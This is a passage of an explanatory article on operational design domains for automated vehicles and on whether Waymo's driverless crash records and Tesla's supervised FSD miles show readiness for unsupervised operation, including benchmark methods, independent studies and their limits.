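# Operational design domains and whether driving miles show that a self-driving car is ready to run without supervision

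## What an operational design domain is

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions for which engineers design an automated driving system (ADS), including the roads, weather, hours, speeds and other traffic. An ADS is the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task on a sustained basis. A robotaxi's ODD might be city streets when it isn't snowing, and an airport shuttle's might be an enclosed track. Every ADS now on the road is limited to some ODD.

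Companies that want to remove the human driver cite the miles their vehicles have driven as evidence of readiness. Critics, including the human-factors researcher Missy Cummings, respond that those miles are weaker evidence than they seem. Much of the disagreement is about where and in what conditions the cars drove those miles, so the operational design domain (ODD) needs to be explained first.

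### The definition and the driving levels

The usual definition of an operational design domain (ODD) comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which engineers know as J3016. It defines an ODD as the conditions in which a system, or a single feature of it, is "specifically designed to function". The typical limits are weather, geography, time of day, traffic and road features. In one of SAE's examples, a truck carries parts from a seaport to a distribution centre 30 miles away, only by day and only on the roads of that route.

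An ODD describes the conditions in which the maker intends the system to operate. Makers usually base it on what the technology can do, but SAE International notes that they may also limit it for business reasons such as revenue or risk management. A narrow ODD therefore does not prove that a system is weak.

SAE also sorts driving automation into levels, from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed, but a human driver must supervise at all times. From Level 3 upward, the system performs the whole driving task, though at Level 3 it may prompt a person to take over and depends on that person responding. A Level 4 system needs no human driver within its ODD. If a part fails or conditions no longer fit the ODD, it brings the car to a safe stop by itself.

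Level 5 differs from Level 4 in having no ODD. A Level 5 system can drive anywhere in its region of the world, in any road conditions, where a typically skilled person could reasonably drive an ordinary car. White-out snow, flooded roads and glare ice can still stop it, as they stop human drivers, and it may pull over and wait for them to clear. A car can also qualify as Level 5 even if the law bars it from crossing a border. No such system exists, and Betz, Lutwitzi and Peters (2024), in *A new Taxonomy for Automated Driving*, expected none for decades.

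A description of a system needs both its level and its ODD, because the level alone doesn't show what the system can do. The manufacturer assigns the level according to its design intent, and SAE acknowledges that no set of tests could conclusively verify it. A prototype intended for Level 4 is still Level 4 when an employee sits behind the wheel ready to take over. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades, yet a Level 3 system for open roads and bad weather is much harder to engineer. Betz and colleagues add that Level 4 cars may differ in whether they can drive at night.

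### How engineers write an ODD down

SAE leaves open how much detail an ODD statement needs and in what order. For that there is ISO's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2022), the draft of a standard that appeared in 2023 as ISO 34503. It puts every condition under one of three headings:

- Scenery elements are whatever stays in place: zones, road types, slopes and curves, lanes, signs, surfaces, junctions, roundabouts. A bridge that opens for ships is scenery, because its location never changes.
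- Environmental conditions cover air temperature, wind, rain, snow, particles in the air, light and, a little unexpectedly, the data connection.
- Dynamic elements are whatever moves, meaning the other road users and the vehicle itself.

An ODD statement includes some attributes, excludes others and attaches conditions to the rest. Under ISO's rules, a broad attribute includes everything beneath it, so a maker that writes "rain" has claimed all rain, including cloudbursts. If the car can manage only light rain, under 2.5 mm an hour, the statement has to give that figure. A conditional entry makes one attribute depend on another, so a car may drive at 70 km/h in the dry but only 40 km/h in the rain. A limit can also include a duration, such as heavy rain for up to two minutes.

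Hawkins, in *Defining the operating environment*, guidance from the University of York, gives two reasons for limiting an operational design domain. The car may not perceive well enough in some conditions, as when a low sun shines into its cameras, or it may not act reliably, as when water or ice lengthens its stopping distance. He also warns that if the domain's definition leaves out a condition that affects safety, testers may never consider it. The gap then carries over into the safety case, the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting.

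The PEGASUS project used a different scheme, with six layers running from road geometry to digital information. Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado (2026), engineers at the company Torc Robotics, build on it in *From Operational Design Domain to Action*. They object that any ODD specifies where a system may drive but not what it must be able to do there. They would add measurable competencies, such as changing lanes in rain at 105 km/h with a target gap of two seconds. Without such an addition, an ODD that permits rain contains no information on how well the car handles it.

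### What the streets contain

The target operational domain (TOD) is the real conditions that the vehicle may encounter where its operator deploys it. BSI (2023), the British standards body, notes that the TOD may include conditions outside the ODD. For example, a company can exclude flooded streets from the ODD, but streets where the vehicle operates may still flood. ISO goes further and expects that in practice no ODD statement will cover every occurrence in the TOD.

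If an operator calls its cars in before each storm, the fleet gathers miles only where the ODD and the TOD overlap, so even an enormous total may include no miles driven in a storm.

### Why frequencies matter as well as the list

Two cities can contain the same situations and still be very different places to drive, because the situations occur at different rates. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, a technical report whose main example is automatic trains, illustrates this effect with a toy program that sorts photographs of cats and dogs. The program classifies 95% of cats and 85% of dogs correctly. The same program is therefore 94% accurate on a test set of 900 cats and 100 dogs, but 86% accurate on one of 100 cats and 900 dogs. Germany has roughly four cats to every three dogs, and at that ratio the accuracy is 90.7%.

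The arithmetic carries over to cars. Let p be the share of miles that a fleet drives in a given condition and r its crash rate in that condition. The overall rate is then the sum

R = p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + p₃r₃ + …

over all conditions. Suppose, with invented figures, that a car has 1 crash per million miles on dry roads and 4 on wet ones. In a city where 5% of miles are wet, R is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 4 = 1.15. In a city where 40% are wet, R is 0.60 × 1 + 0.40 × 4 = 2.20. The ODD permits wet roads in both cities and the car is identical, yet it crashes nearly twice as often in the second.

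Real domains have far more than two conditions. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025) treats the TOD as a space with one dimension for each variable, such as weather, road type or light, and counts each combination of levels as a separate category. Ten variables with four levels each give 4¹⁰ combinations, just over a million, many of which will rarely or never occur in ordinary driving.

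*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) considers a case in which the software fails only in some situations within a single subdomain. Road miles are random samples of everyday driving, so they reveal the fault quickly if everyday driving often enters that subdomain. If it rarely does, staged tests spread evenly over all the subdomains work better. With n subdomains, the two methods perform about equally well when the faulty one makes up 1/n of everyday driving.

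Frequencies also change with the seasons. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) notes that the rate of dangerous events may change when summer testing is used to predict the following winter, or when operation moves to another climate or region. A difference between the conditions of testing and later use is called distribution shift. Some writers want the ODD itself to include the expected frequencies. A checklist by Koopman and Fratrik, which Hawkins reproduces, includes the expected distribution of rare elements such as toll booths and police traffic stops. Wiesbrock would assign a probability to every class of situation, and he reports that in his own experiments, test sets chosen using even a rough model of the frequencies did better than those chosen without one.

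### At the edge of the domain

A car without a driver has to detect when it is leaving its ODD and respond. ISO describes this detection as continuously comparing the ODD with the current conditions around the car. The car should also look ahead for approaching limits so that it has time to respond.

A Level 3 system then asks a person to take over and keeps driving for at least several seconds while it waits. A Level 4 system may offer control to someone on board if its design allows, but it can't rely on anyone accepting. It must be able to reach a minimal risk condition, which SAE International defines as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. The car might stop in its lane, pull onto the shoulder with its hazard lights on, or drive itself back to the depot. It may briefly leave its ODD while doing so. ISO also allows a degraded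 mode, in which the car keeps driving with reduced capability.

A vehicle does not always leave its ODD when a required condition lapses. If the ODD requires visible lane lines and the paint has worn away over a short stretch, the system may compensate by using its map or following the car ahead. SAE leaves it to the system to determine when such a change has lasted too long.

Some limits are far easier to detect than others. A map boundary is fixed, so the car only has to compare its position with a stored line, and the route planner can reject the trip before it starts. Glare from a low sun is harder, but the car can calculate the sun's direction from the date, the time, and its own location and heading. The depth of water on a road is harder still. It can change within minutes, maps don't record it, and a camera sees only the surface, which looks much the same over a shallow puddle as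 over a flooded dip. The car has to infer the depth from kerbs, other vehicles or stored data about the road beneath.

Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026), in *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, measured how well general-purpose AI models recognise ODD conditions in pictures. They collected 2,320 photographs, ten for each of 232 concepts such as road markings, signs, surface damage and weather, and had four models name what each photograph showed. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, identified the right concept in 73% of the images. On weather alone, scores ranged from 32% to 77%. Ünal and colleagues call this insufficient for a stand-alone onboard sensor, since a car that misses a violation may drive on in conditions it can't handle. False alarms are also dangerous, because they can make a car stop needlessly in dense traffic. The models date from 2024 and 2025, the test used still photographs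 taken mostly by day, and a robotaxi has other sensors and purpose-built software, so the figures don't measure the performance of any fleet in service. They do show that recognising its own limits is a separate skill, which a car that drives well could lack.

During trials, ISO allows a safety operator or a dispatcher to watch for the limits of the operational design domain in the car's place. Miles driven that way are weak evidence that the car could have recognized those limits by itself.

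### A robotaxi's ODD, checked against another city

Take an imaginary robotaxi company in a dry American city with streets on a grid. A short ODD might read:

- Included: a mapped zone of 150 square kilometres; city streets with gradients up to 6%; traffic lights and four-way stops; day and night; cars, cyclists and pedestrians; air temperatures above 4 °C; mobile data coverage.
- Excluded: motorways, roundabouts, fog, standing water, snowfall, snow or ice on the road, and rain of 2.5 mm an hour or more.
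- Conditional: below 60 km/h in the dry and below 40 km/h in rain; gaps in the lane lines of no more than 100 metres.

Betz and colleagues use a shorthand that would write this statement as 4 | US | ★ | U | NR | v3 | light rain only. The code describes a Level 4 system that drives in the United States, among all road users, on urban roads, by day or night, on wet but frost-free roads, and below 60 km/h.

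Now suppose that the company wants to open in an old, hilly city in the north, in January.

| Attribute | The northern city in January | Inside the ODD? |
|---|---|---|
| Zone | Streets that the company has never mapped | No, until it maps them |
| Road type | City streets | Yes |
| Gradient | Hills of up to 10% | Not on the steepest streets |
| Lane lines | Snow hides them for days | No |
| Surface | Packed snow, slush, ice | No |
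| Junctions | Traffic lights, four-way stops, a few roundabouts | Yes, if the route avoids the roundabouts |
| Air temperature | −12 to 2 °C | No |
| Precipitation | Snow on one day in three | Not on those days |
| Light | Dark by half past four | Yes |
| Road users | Cars, cyclists, pedestrians, snow ploughs | Unclear for the ploughs |
| Data coverage | Good throughout | Yes |
| Speed | Limits below 60 km/h | Yes |

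The company can deal with some of the failures by spending money on maps or planning routes carefully. Ice and hidden lane lines are harder to deal with. The company can wait for the thaw, or it can redesign the car and write a wider ODD, which changes one letter in the shorthand, from R (wet roads) to I (ice and snow). If it widens the ODD, the miles already driven include no driving in the newly added conditions.

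The rows marked "yes" need closer checking than they usually get. Both cities have darkness and pedestrians, but in winter a larger share of the northern city's trips takes place in the dark, and pedestrians there walk in the road where snowbanks block the pavement. The ODD permits all of this, but the shares p in the sum above have still changed. If the company ran the same check in July, it could find few problems besides the map and a few hills, and it would learn nothing about winter conditions.

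### The kinds of miles

Supervised miles are miles the system drives while a person in the vehicle watches and can intervene. That person may be the car's owner, as with Tesla's customers, or a safety driver employed by the developer. SAE reserves the word "supervise" for drivers who use Level 1 or 2 features, but common usage covers both owners and safety drivers.

Driverless miles are miles driven with no human driver or safety monitor in the vehicle. Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several American cities, calls them rider-only miles. The car may carry passengers, and staff elsewhere may send it advice or information, which SAE calls remote assistance.

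Simulated miles are miles that the software drives through a computer model of roads and traffic. SAE's vocabulary has no entry for them. Engineers choose the mix of conditions, so they can test the software in a blizzard as often as they like without anyone getting hurt. The result depends on that mix and on how faithfully the model reproduces the road, the sensors and the people.

Companies usually publish their miles as a single total. Waymo's was 170.7 million rider-only miles at the end of 2025. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) divides that total into 40.2% in Phoenix, 31.4% in San Francisco, 22.2% in Los Angeles and 6.3% in Austin. None of these cities has a regular snow season. What do miles driven in one domain show about whether a car can drive without supervision there or elsewhere?

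## Waymo's driverless crash record as evidence of readiness

Waymo is the only company that publishes enough driverless mileage for outsiders to test that question with crash rates. By the end of June 2026, according to Waymo's safety page, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver: 92.1 million in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta.

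Waymo calculates that over this distance its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had in the same areas, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death.

### Why driverless miles could be the best evidence

On supervised miles, the person behind the wheel may have prevented crashes. A crash rate over driverless miles measures the service the company proposes to run, including any remote assistance.

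On public roads, the cars also encounter everyday situations as often as they naturally occur, including hazards that engineers might not think to put in a staged test or simulation. This advantage is limited to the streets and seasons in which the fleet drives.

Waymo's cars now drive enough miles that they regularly encounter difficult situations, such as pedestrians who appear from behind parked cars and drivers who run red lights. Waymo argues that its crash rate could not be so far below that of human drivers if its cars handled many of these situations badly.

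Waymo's crash record shows how many injuries have occurred, which a design review or a simulation can only predict. Outsiders can check the count because Waymo posts the federal report number of each crash, the miles it has driven in each location and the human data it uses for comparison. Because injury crashes are rare, the argument depends on a large total of miles, which nobody had until recently. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), an early comparison with Uber drivers in San Francisco, used about one million driverless Waymo miles.

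Waymo's current figures include every crash regardless of who was at fault:

| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Multiplied by the miles driven, the rates in the first row give about 182 injury crashes, where the benchmark predicts about 1,023. The last row gives only about 3 serious crashes, where the benchmark predicts 58. Three more serious crashes would have lowered the reduction from 95% to 90%, which is still large, but the figure depends on very few events.

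The reductions also differ by type of crash. Waymo counts 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the benchmark's prediction of 404, and 2 single-vehicle injury crashes, compared with 72. For front-to-rear crashes, the numbers are 88 and 169, a 48% reduction. These crashes now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes.

### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

A human benchmark is the crash rate of human drivers, used for comparison with an automated fleet's. People don't record how many miles they drive on each street or report every minor collision, so Waymo's researchers have to build the benchmark from public records.

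Comparisons of Waymo's crash record with that of human drivers use outcomes that appear in both sets of records. Waymo's crashes are recorded under the Standing General Order (SGO), which has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles to NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency, since 2021. These reports include bumps that police would never hear about. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions with vehicles or objects, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. Waymo therefore bases its headline comparison on injuries and airbag deployments.

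For human drivers, the researchers use police-reported crashes and mileage estimates from the counties where Waymo operates. They include only passenger vehicles and exclude freeways, where Waymo has driven too little for a comparison.

Next they count crashed vehicles instead of crashes, because counting crashes would make robotaxis look worse than they are. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then collide. There was one crash in 200 miles, but each driver crashed after 100. A robotaxi company counts only its own car's miles, so a robotaxi that crashed every 100 miles would seem twice as bad as these drivers if it were compared with the rate of one in 200. In 2022, American drivers had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles.

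Drivers don't report every crash to the police. NHTSA's researchers estimate that police records miss 32% of injury crashes, so the recorded rate has to be divided by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. Waymo applies this correction only to the any-injury benchmark. It leaves the airbag and serious-injury benchmarks as the police recorded them, so if some of those crashes also go unreported, Waymo looks worse in the comparison than it should.

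The last step adjusts for where in the city the cars drive. Let w be the share of Waymo's miles in a small area and h the human crash rate there. The benchmark is then

B = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + w₃h₃ + …

over all the areas. This is the same kind of sum as the one for an ODD's conditions, with human crash rates and Waymo's mix of miles. With invented figures, suppose that people have 6 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving downtown. Their overall rate is 2.8. A robotaxi fleet that does 70% of its driving downtown has a benchmark of 0.70 × 6 + 0.30 × 2 = 4.8. If the fleet's own rate were 2.8, it would look exactly average without the adjustment and 42% better than average with it.

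Waymo still can't adjust the comparison for time of day, even though crash rates are higher late at night, because the human mileage figures are annual averages. Neither the Waymo nor the human data includes much driving in snow. Police records don't count an untouched vehicle as part of a crash, so for consistency Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car. The comparison would therefore omit a crash in which a robotaxi swerved and caused two other cars to collide.

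### The published studies by Waymo's researchers and Swiss Re

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed paper whose six authors all work for Waymo, applied this method to 56.7 million miles driven up to January 2025. It sorted the crashes into 11 types and found the largest reduction at intersections, where injury crashes with other vehicles were 96% below the benchmark (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). Injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcycles were also below the benchmark by statistically significant amounts. Waymo's cars did not do significantly worse than human drivers in any of the 11 types, though there may have been too few crashes of the rarer types to tell.

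The overall estimate has been steady. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, a paper by Waymo's researchers, put the reduction in injury crashes at 80% after 7.1 million miles. The current figure is 82%, after 38 times the distance and in more cities. The method has changed, so the two numbers aren't strictly comparable, but an early result that owed much to luck would probably have shrunk by now.

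Insurance claims reflect responsibility more closely than crash counts do, because a third-party liability claim arises when someone else seeks payment for damage or injury. They also include incidents that the police never recorded. In a 2024 study led by the reinsurer Swiss Re, Di Lillo and colleagues compared Waymo's claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with those of human drivers. Waymo reports that its cars had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims. Four of the six authors (Gode, Scanlon, Chen and Victor) also wrote Waymo's own crash studies, so this isn't an outside audit, although the claims data are independent of the police records. An earlier study by a similar team, covering 3.8 million miles, found 76% fewer property-damage claims and no bodily-injury claims.

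### The IIHS study

The most independent check so far is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a July preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund. To account for unreported crashes, Waymo's researchers add an estimate of them to the human total. Teoh and colleagues instead removed from the driverless total the crashes that an ordinary driver would not have reported.

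The study used the SGO reports that all companies had filed from July 2021 to December 2024. Companies often file several reports on one crash, so the 1,692 records covered 977 incidents. Based on the narratives, the study excluded 239 incidents that happened off public roads, happened while a person was driving, or weren't really crashes (a parking-gate arm coming down on a car, for example). It also excluded two with no usable narrative, which left 736.

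For each of these, the three authors asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. They answered yes, maybe or no. At least two of them had to agree, and all three discussed the remaining cases. An airbag deployment always counted as yes. If someone complained of pain but left the scene, that usually counted as no.

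Of the 736 crashes, 159 (22%) were classified as yes or maybe. Waymo's cars were involved in 89 of these, 64 of them while driverless. The cars drove 49.96 million driverless miles in the period, so their driverless crash rate was 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had about 900,000 police-reported crash involvements in 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million. Waymo's driverless rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 60% to 75%.

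Waymo's cars had injury crashes 81% less often than human drivers and single-vehicle crashes 85% less often. In two-vehicle crashes, they ran into the car in front twice, a rate 91% below the human one. Other drivers ran into them from behind 13 times, a rate 40% below the human one, though that difference could be chance. Crashes with cyclists were 19% more frequent than for human drivers, but there were only three, and the confidence interval runs from 62% below the human rate to nearly four times that rate. On its much larger current mileage, Waymo reports 86% fewer injury crashes with cyclists.

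The 68% figure depends on the three readers' judgment of which crashes to count. The sample contains 372 Waymo crashes with no driver in the car, and the authors counted 64 of them. Counting all 372 would put Waymo's rate at about 7.4 per million miles, nearly twice the human rate, but would compare trivial scrapes with crashes serious enough for a police report. For Waymo's rate to match the human rate, about 203 would have to count, which would mean that the authors wrongly excluded 139 of the other 308. Some errors are likely, since the federal data mention police involvement in 16% of the crashes across all companies that the authors coded as "no." If 16% of the 308 belonged in the count, Waymo's rate would still be about 44% below the human rate. The authors also counted every "maybe," which raised Waymo's rate, and 39 of the 64 were maybes.

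The narratives also have a weakness, because the companies write them. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, had a language model rate a larger set of SGO reports by a similar standard. Among crashes where another field of the report named a police agency, the model rated 46% as not reportable because the narrative never mentioned the police. Jang also compared the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage, and found that the share of crashes in which one car turns across another's path was less than half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. This comparison can't show whether a fleet crashes more or less often overall, but it fits the large reductions at intersections that Kusano and colleagues reported.

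#### Results by city

The 68% is an average over four cities with very different totals:

| City | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million | Human rate per million | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +4% |

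The Austin figure, which is 3% in the preprint and 4% in IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), means almost nothing by itself because it is based on only two crashes. With one crash, Waymo's rate there would have been 48% below the human rate.

San Francisco shows more clearly how much the result depends on the benchmark. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there than a human benchmark of 6.71 per million miles. Figures from Teoh and colleagues imply a 76% reduction, against a human rate of 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5 in that fivefold gap between the human rates, and geography probably explains much of the rest. Teoh and colleagues averaged over an urban area that includes Oakland and other nearby places, while Waymo weights its benchmark towards the streets where its cars work. Their comparison understates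 Waymo's advantage if those streets are unusually dangerous, while the 90% figure overstates it if the weighting overcorrects. By both methods, Waymo's injury crash rate in San Francisco is well below that of human drivers.

#### The authors' limits

Teoh and colleagues restrict their conclusions to the vehicles they studied. Waymo's ODD included no freeways at the time, so the researchers excluded freeways from the human figures. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, and there are no mileage figures to show how much of the difference in crash rates comes from slower streets. The researchers also call the coding subjective and warn that the results may not hold for Waymo's future locations.

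These findings may not hold for other companies either. Cruise, a robotaxi company that stopped driverless operation in October 2023, had 41 reportable driverless crashes in the same data. It released no mileage that Teoh and colleagues could use, so they could not compute its crash rate. They could compute Waymo's only because the company volunteers its mileage, and they had to take its word for the total. Teoh and Kidd had also written a checklist for such studies with Waymo researchers. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, concluded that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", and that the federal reporting system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

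### Objections to the comparison

The benchmark includes people who drive drunk, exhausted or while looking at a phone. Teoh and colleagues acknowledge this and note that a crash rate below that benchmark does not by itself make a fleet "safe". Waymo replies that it aims to measure the change from how people drive now, and that nobody can compute a crash rate for sober, attentive people because nobody knows how many miles they drive. It also cites a RAND model in which releasing cars only slightly safer than people prevents more harm than waiting years for much better ones.

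Waymo's injury rate is 18% of the benchmark, so careful drivers would match it only if they had fewer than a fifth as many injury crashes per mile as drivers overall. The comparison does not show whether Waymo's cars drive better than a careful person, but Waymo would still have an advantage over a slightly stricter benchmark.

Insurance data suggest that newer vehicles explain little of Waymo's advantage over human drivers. When Di Lillo and colleagues compared Waymo only with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, the reduction in claims went from 88% to 86% for property damage and from 92% to 90% for bodily injury. These results count against critics in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), who say that comparing new, sensor-laden vehicles with an average fleet full of old ones mostly proves that automatic emergency braking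 works. Emergency braking also mainly prevents rear-end crashes, while Waymo's largest reductions are at intersections.

Another objection is that robotaxis often drive with nobody inside, so fewer people are aboard to be hurt in a crash. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports state data showing that nearly half of Waymo's California miles in the third quarter of 2026 were driven with nobody inside. Jang measured the effect among crashes serious enough to pass his threshold. Someone was hurt in 66% of the human crashes and 28% of the driverless ones, but in 44% of the driverless ones with a passenger aboard. Empty cars thus account for about 42% of the apparent difference in severity. This weakens the injury comparison, including the 81% figure from IIHS. It affects the airbag comparison much less, because Waymo says airbags fire whether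 or not anyone is in the car, and airbag crashes are down by a similar amount. The 68% figure from IIHS also includes crashes that hurt nobody.

The uncertainty in comparing Waymo with human drivers comes almost entirely from the smaller group, so it depends on how many crashes Waymo's cars have had. Infobae also points out that Waymo's total mileage is tiny beside the three trillion miles that Americans drive each year, but this has little bearing on the statistics. Waymo's cars have had too few fatal crashes for a reliable comparison of deaths. At the human rate in the IIHS data, 50 million miles would produce about one fatal crash, so the fact that Teoh and colleagues found none is weak evidence. Waymo publishes no separate comparison for deaths. The federal reports include one death, from September 2025. According to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, on the news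 site tucson.com, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car and fell, and another car struck him and drove off.

#### Failures that aren't crashes

A robotaxi can do harm without hitting anything. In early March 2026, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin, and such incidents rarely appear in federal crash data, according to thevergetoday.pages.dev's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* (2026). Waymo's answer is that a crash counts if someone runs into its stopped car, but this leaves out ambulance delays that involve no crash.

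Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, objects that aggregate dashboards can serve as publicity that plays down rare failures, embarrassing traffic jams and minor incidents, according to Infobae. In June 2025, Waymo narrowed its page to the most severe outcomes, although it still offers data on minor crashes for download (Waymo, 2025). The change has a good statistical reason, because police records of minor crashes are so incomplete, but it also leaves most of what goes wrong on an ordinary day out of the headline figures.

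Waymo's freeway service is a clearer case of a problem that crash data missed. In May 2026 the company paused the service in Phoenix and other cities to fix how its cars dealt with construction sites. *Data* notes that the federal data contained no Phoenix incident connected with freeway construction. Waymo therefore had to rely on something other than a local crash count to decide that its cars weren't ready for those sites.

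#### The collision in Santa Monica

In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old child in a school zone in Santa Monica, California. The child had minor injuries, and the federal National Transportation Safety Board opened an inquiry. Teoh and colleagues mention the case but caution that such prominent events may not be typical of driverless car crashes.

Through June 2026, Waymo counts 7 crashes with injured pedestrians, compared with about 93 expected from its human-driver benchmark. This is a good reason not to treat a single collision as proof that the cars are unsafe. But school streets at the start and end of the day account for a small part of any fleet's miles, so a car could handle them poorly while its citywide pedestrian crash rate stayed low. To find out whether Waymo's cars do, investigators have to reconstruct what the car's sensors could detect before a collision and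 how the car responded.

### Waymo's own view of what the figures can decide

Waymo's safety page describes its crash statistics as retrospective validation, and Waymo does not claim that they establish readiness. It states that their goal is not to determine what level of safety is reasonable. Waymo uses internal approval criteria and a safety case to claim that a system is "safe enough" before release. That claim has to come before the crash record, because a company can only collect driverless crash data after it has removed the drivers.

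Every update raises the same difficulty, because a new release starts with no driverless miles of its own. The 271.3 million miles come from a series of systems. Waymo pools all its driverless miles, including those driven by older software and hardware, because splitting them up would leave too few crashes in each group. It tests each candidate release separately before putting it into service.

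Waymo claims that the record supports its review process. If the versions that passed its reviews rarely crashed afterward, that is a reason to trust the reviews when Waymo uses them to approve the next version or a new city. This inference is reasonable for small changes, such as a software update on streets where the fleet already drives, but it gets weaker the more the new conditions differ from those the record covers.

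## Tesla's case from supervised miles across a large fleet

Tesla's argument for readiness starts from supervised miles. Amar Ujala's *टेस्ला एफएसडी की बड़ी छलांग* reports that by 24 November 2026 Tesla's customers had driven more than 18 billion miles with Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, about 7.2 billion of them in cities. FSD is a Level 2 system that steers, brakes, changes lanes and handles junctions. The total is more than 60 times Waymo's driverless mileage, but a person supervised all of Tesla's miles.

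### Why a large fleet might need less local proof

If a dangerous situation, such as a mattress sliding off a truck, occurs once in 10 million miles, Tesla's customers would have met it about 100 times in their latest billion miles, which took them a little over three weeks. Waymo's cars were driving about 4 million miles a week in July, according to Basenor's *Tesla Robotaxi Miles* (2026), so they would have met it about once in the same time.

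Tesla's fleet also drives in more kinds of places than a geofenced fleet, which has to stay inside a mapped zone and encounters only the conditions there. Tesla has more than three million cars in the United States, across every state, and it sells FSD in countries including Canada, China, South Korea and Australia. Owners drive in snow, on mountain roads and on unlit country lanes.

Tesla's software learns most of its driving behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by engineers. Tesla's *Article 39*, a submission in support of European approval, describes a neural network that learns to imitate good human driving, with training clips that include emergencies most people never face. Tesla says it collects video when a customer's car meets something unusual or its driver takes over, then retrains the model and sends the new version to the whole fleet. Once the company is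 satisfied with how the model drives in an area, it removes the safety monitor, the employee who rides in a robotaxi to stop it if something goes wrong.

Since one model drives everywhere, training on data from a snowstorm in Minneapolis should also improve driving in Boston. A new city would then require only a check for local peculiarities, not new proof that the car can drive. The ODD in Tesla's *Robotaxi First Responder Interaction Plan* (2025) is correspondingly broad. It covers all public roads, including freeways and rural roads, at any hour and in light or moderate rain, fog and snow. It excludes flooding, heavy rain, snowy or icy roads and hurricane-strength winds.

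Lars Moravy, Tesla's vice president of vehicle engineering, told a Senate committee in February 2026 that differing state regulations create uncertainty, and he asked for one approach across all 50 states, The Washington Times (2026) reported. A national rule would suit a company that expects one model to work everywhere, though it wouldn't necessarily mean less local testing.

Tesla's best evidence that the model transfers to unfamiliar roads comes from Europe. Its engineers supervised FSD for 793,000 miles in eight countries, and Tesla reports no collisions caused by the system's performance. On fixed routes in six European cities, FSD passed more than 99% of 230,000 tests, each an encounter with a feature such as a crosswalk or traffic light. It passed 98.9% of 6,974 roundabout tests, and none of the roughly 77 failures was safety-critical by Tesla's classification. These are good results,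 but engineers were supervising the car, so the results don't show how it would have done alone.

After a car encounters a rare event, Tesla still has to find the right clip in an enormous amount of ordinary driving, and the retrained model has to handle the situation without getting worse at something else. Former Tesla employees who labelled video from FSD cars told Reuters that they had repeatedly seen failures, including a car hitting a concrete wall and cars nearly striking children, according to a letter that Senator Markey's office (2026) published in June. Their accounts support the first half of Tesla's argument because they show that rare failures reach the company, but they don't show how often such failures occur or whether retraining fixed them. The total of 18 billion miles doesn't show this either, because it combines miles driven on years of old software with miles driven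 on the current version.

### From monitored rides to driverless ones

Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, all with safety monitors, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). Witnesses later saw a car with nobody in the front seats, and Electrek reported that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had confirmed that the company was testing without a supervisor.

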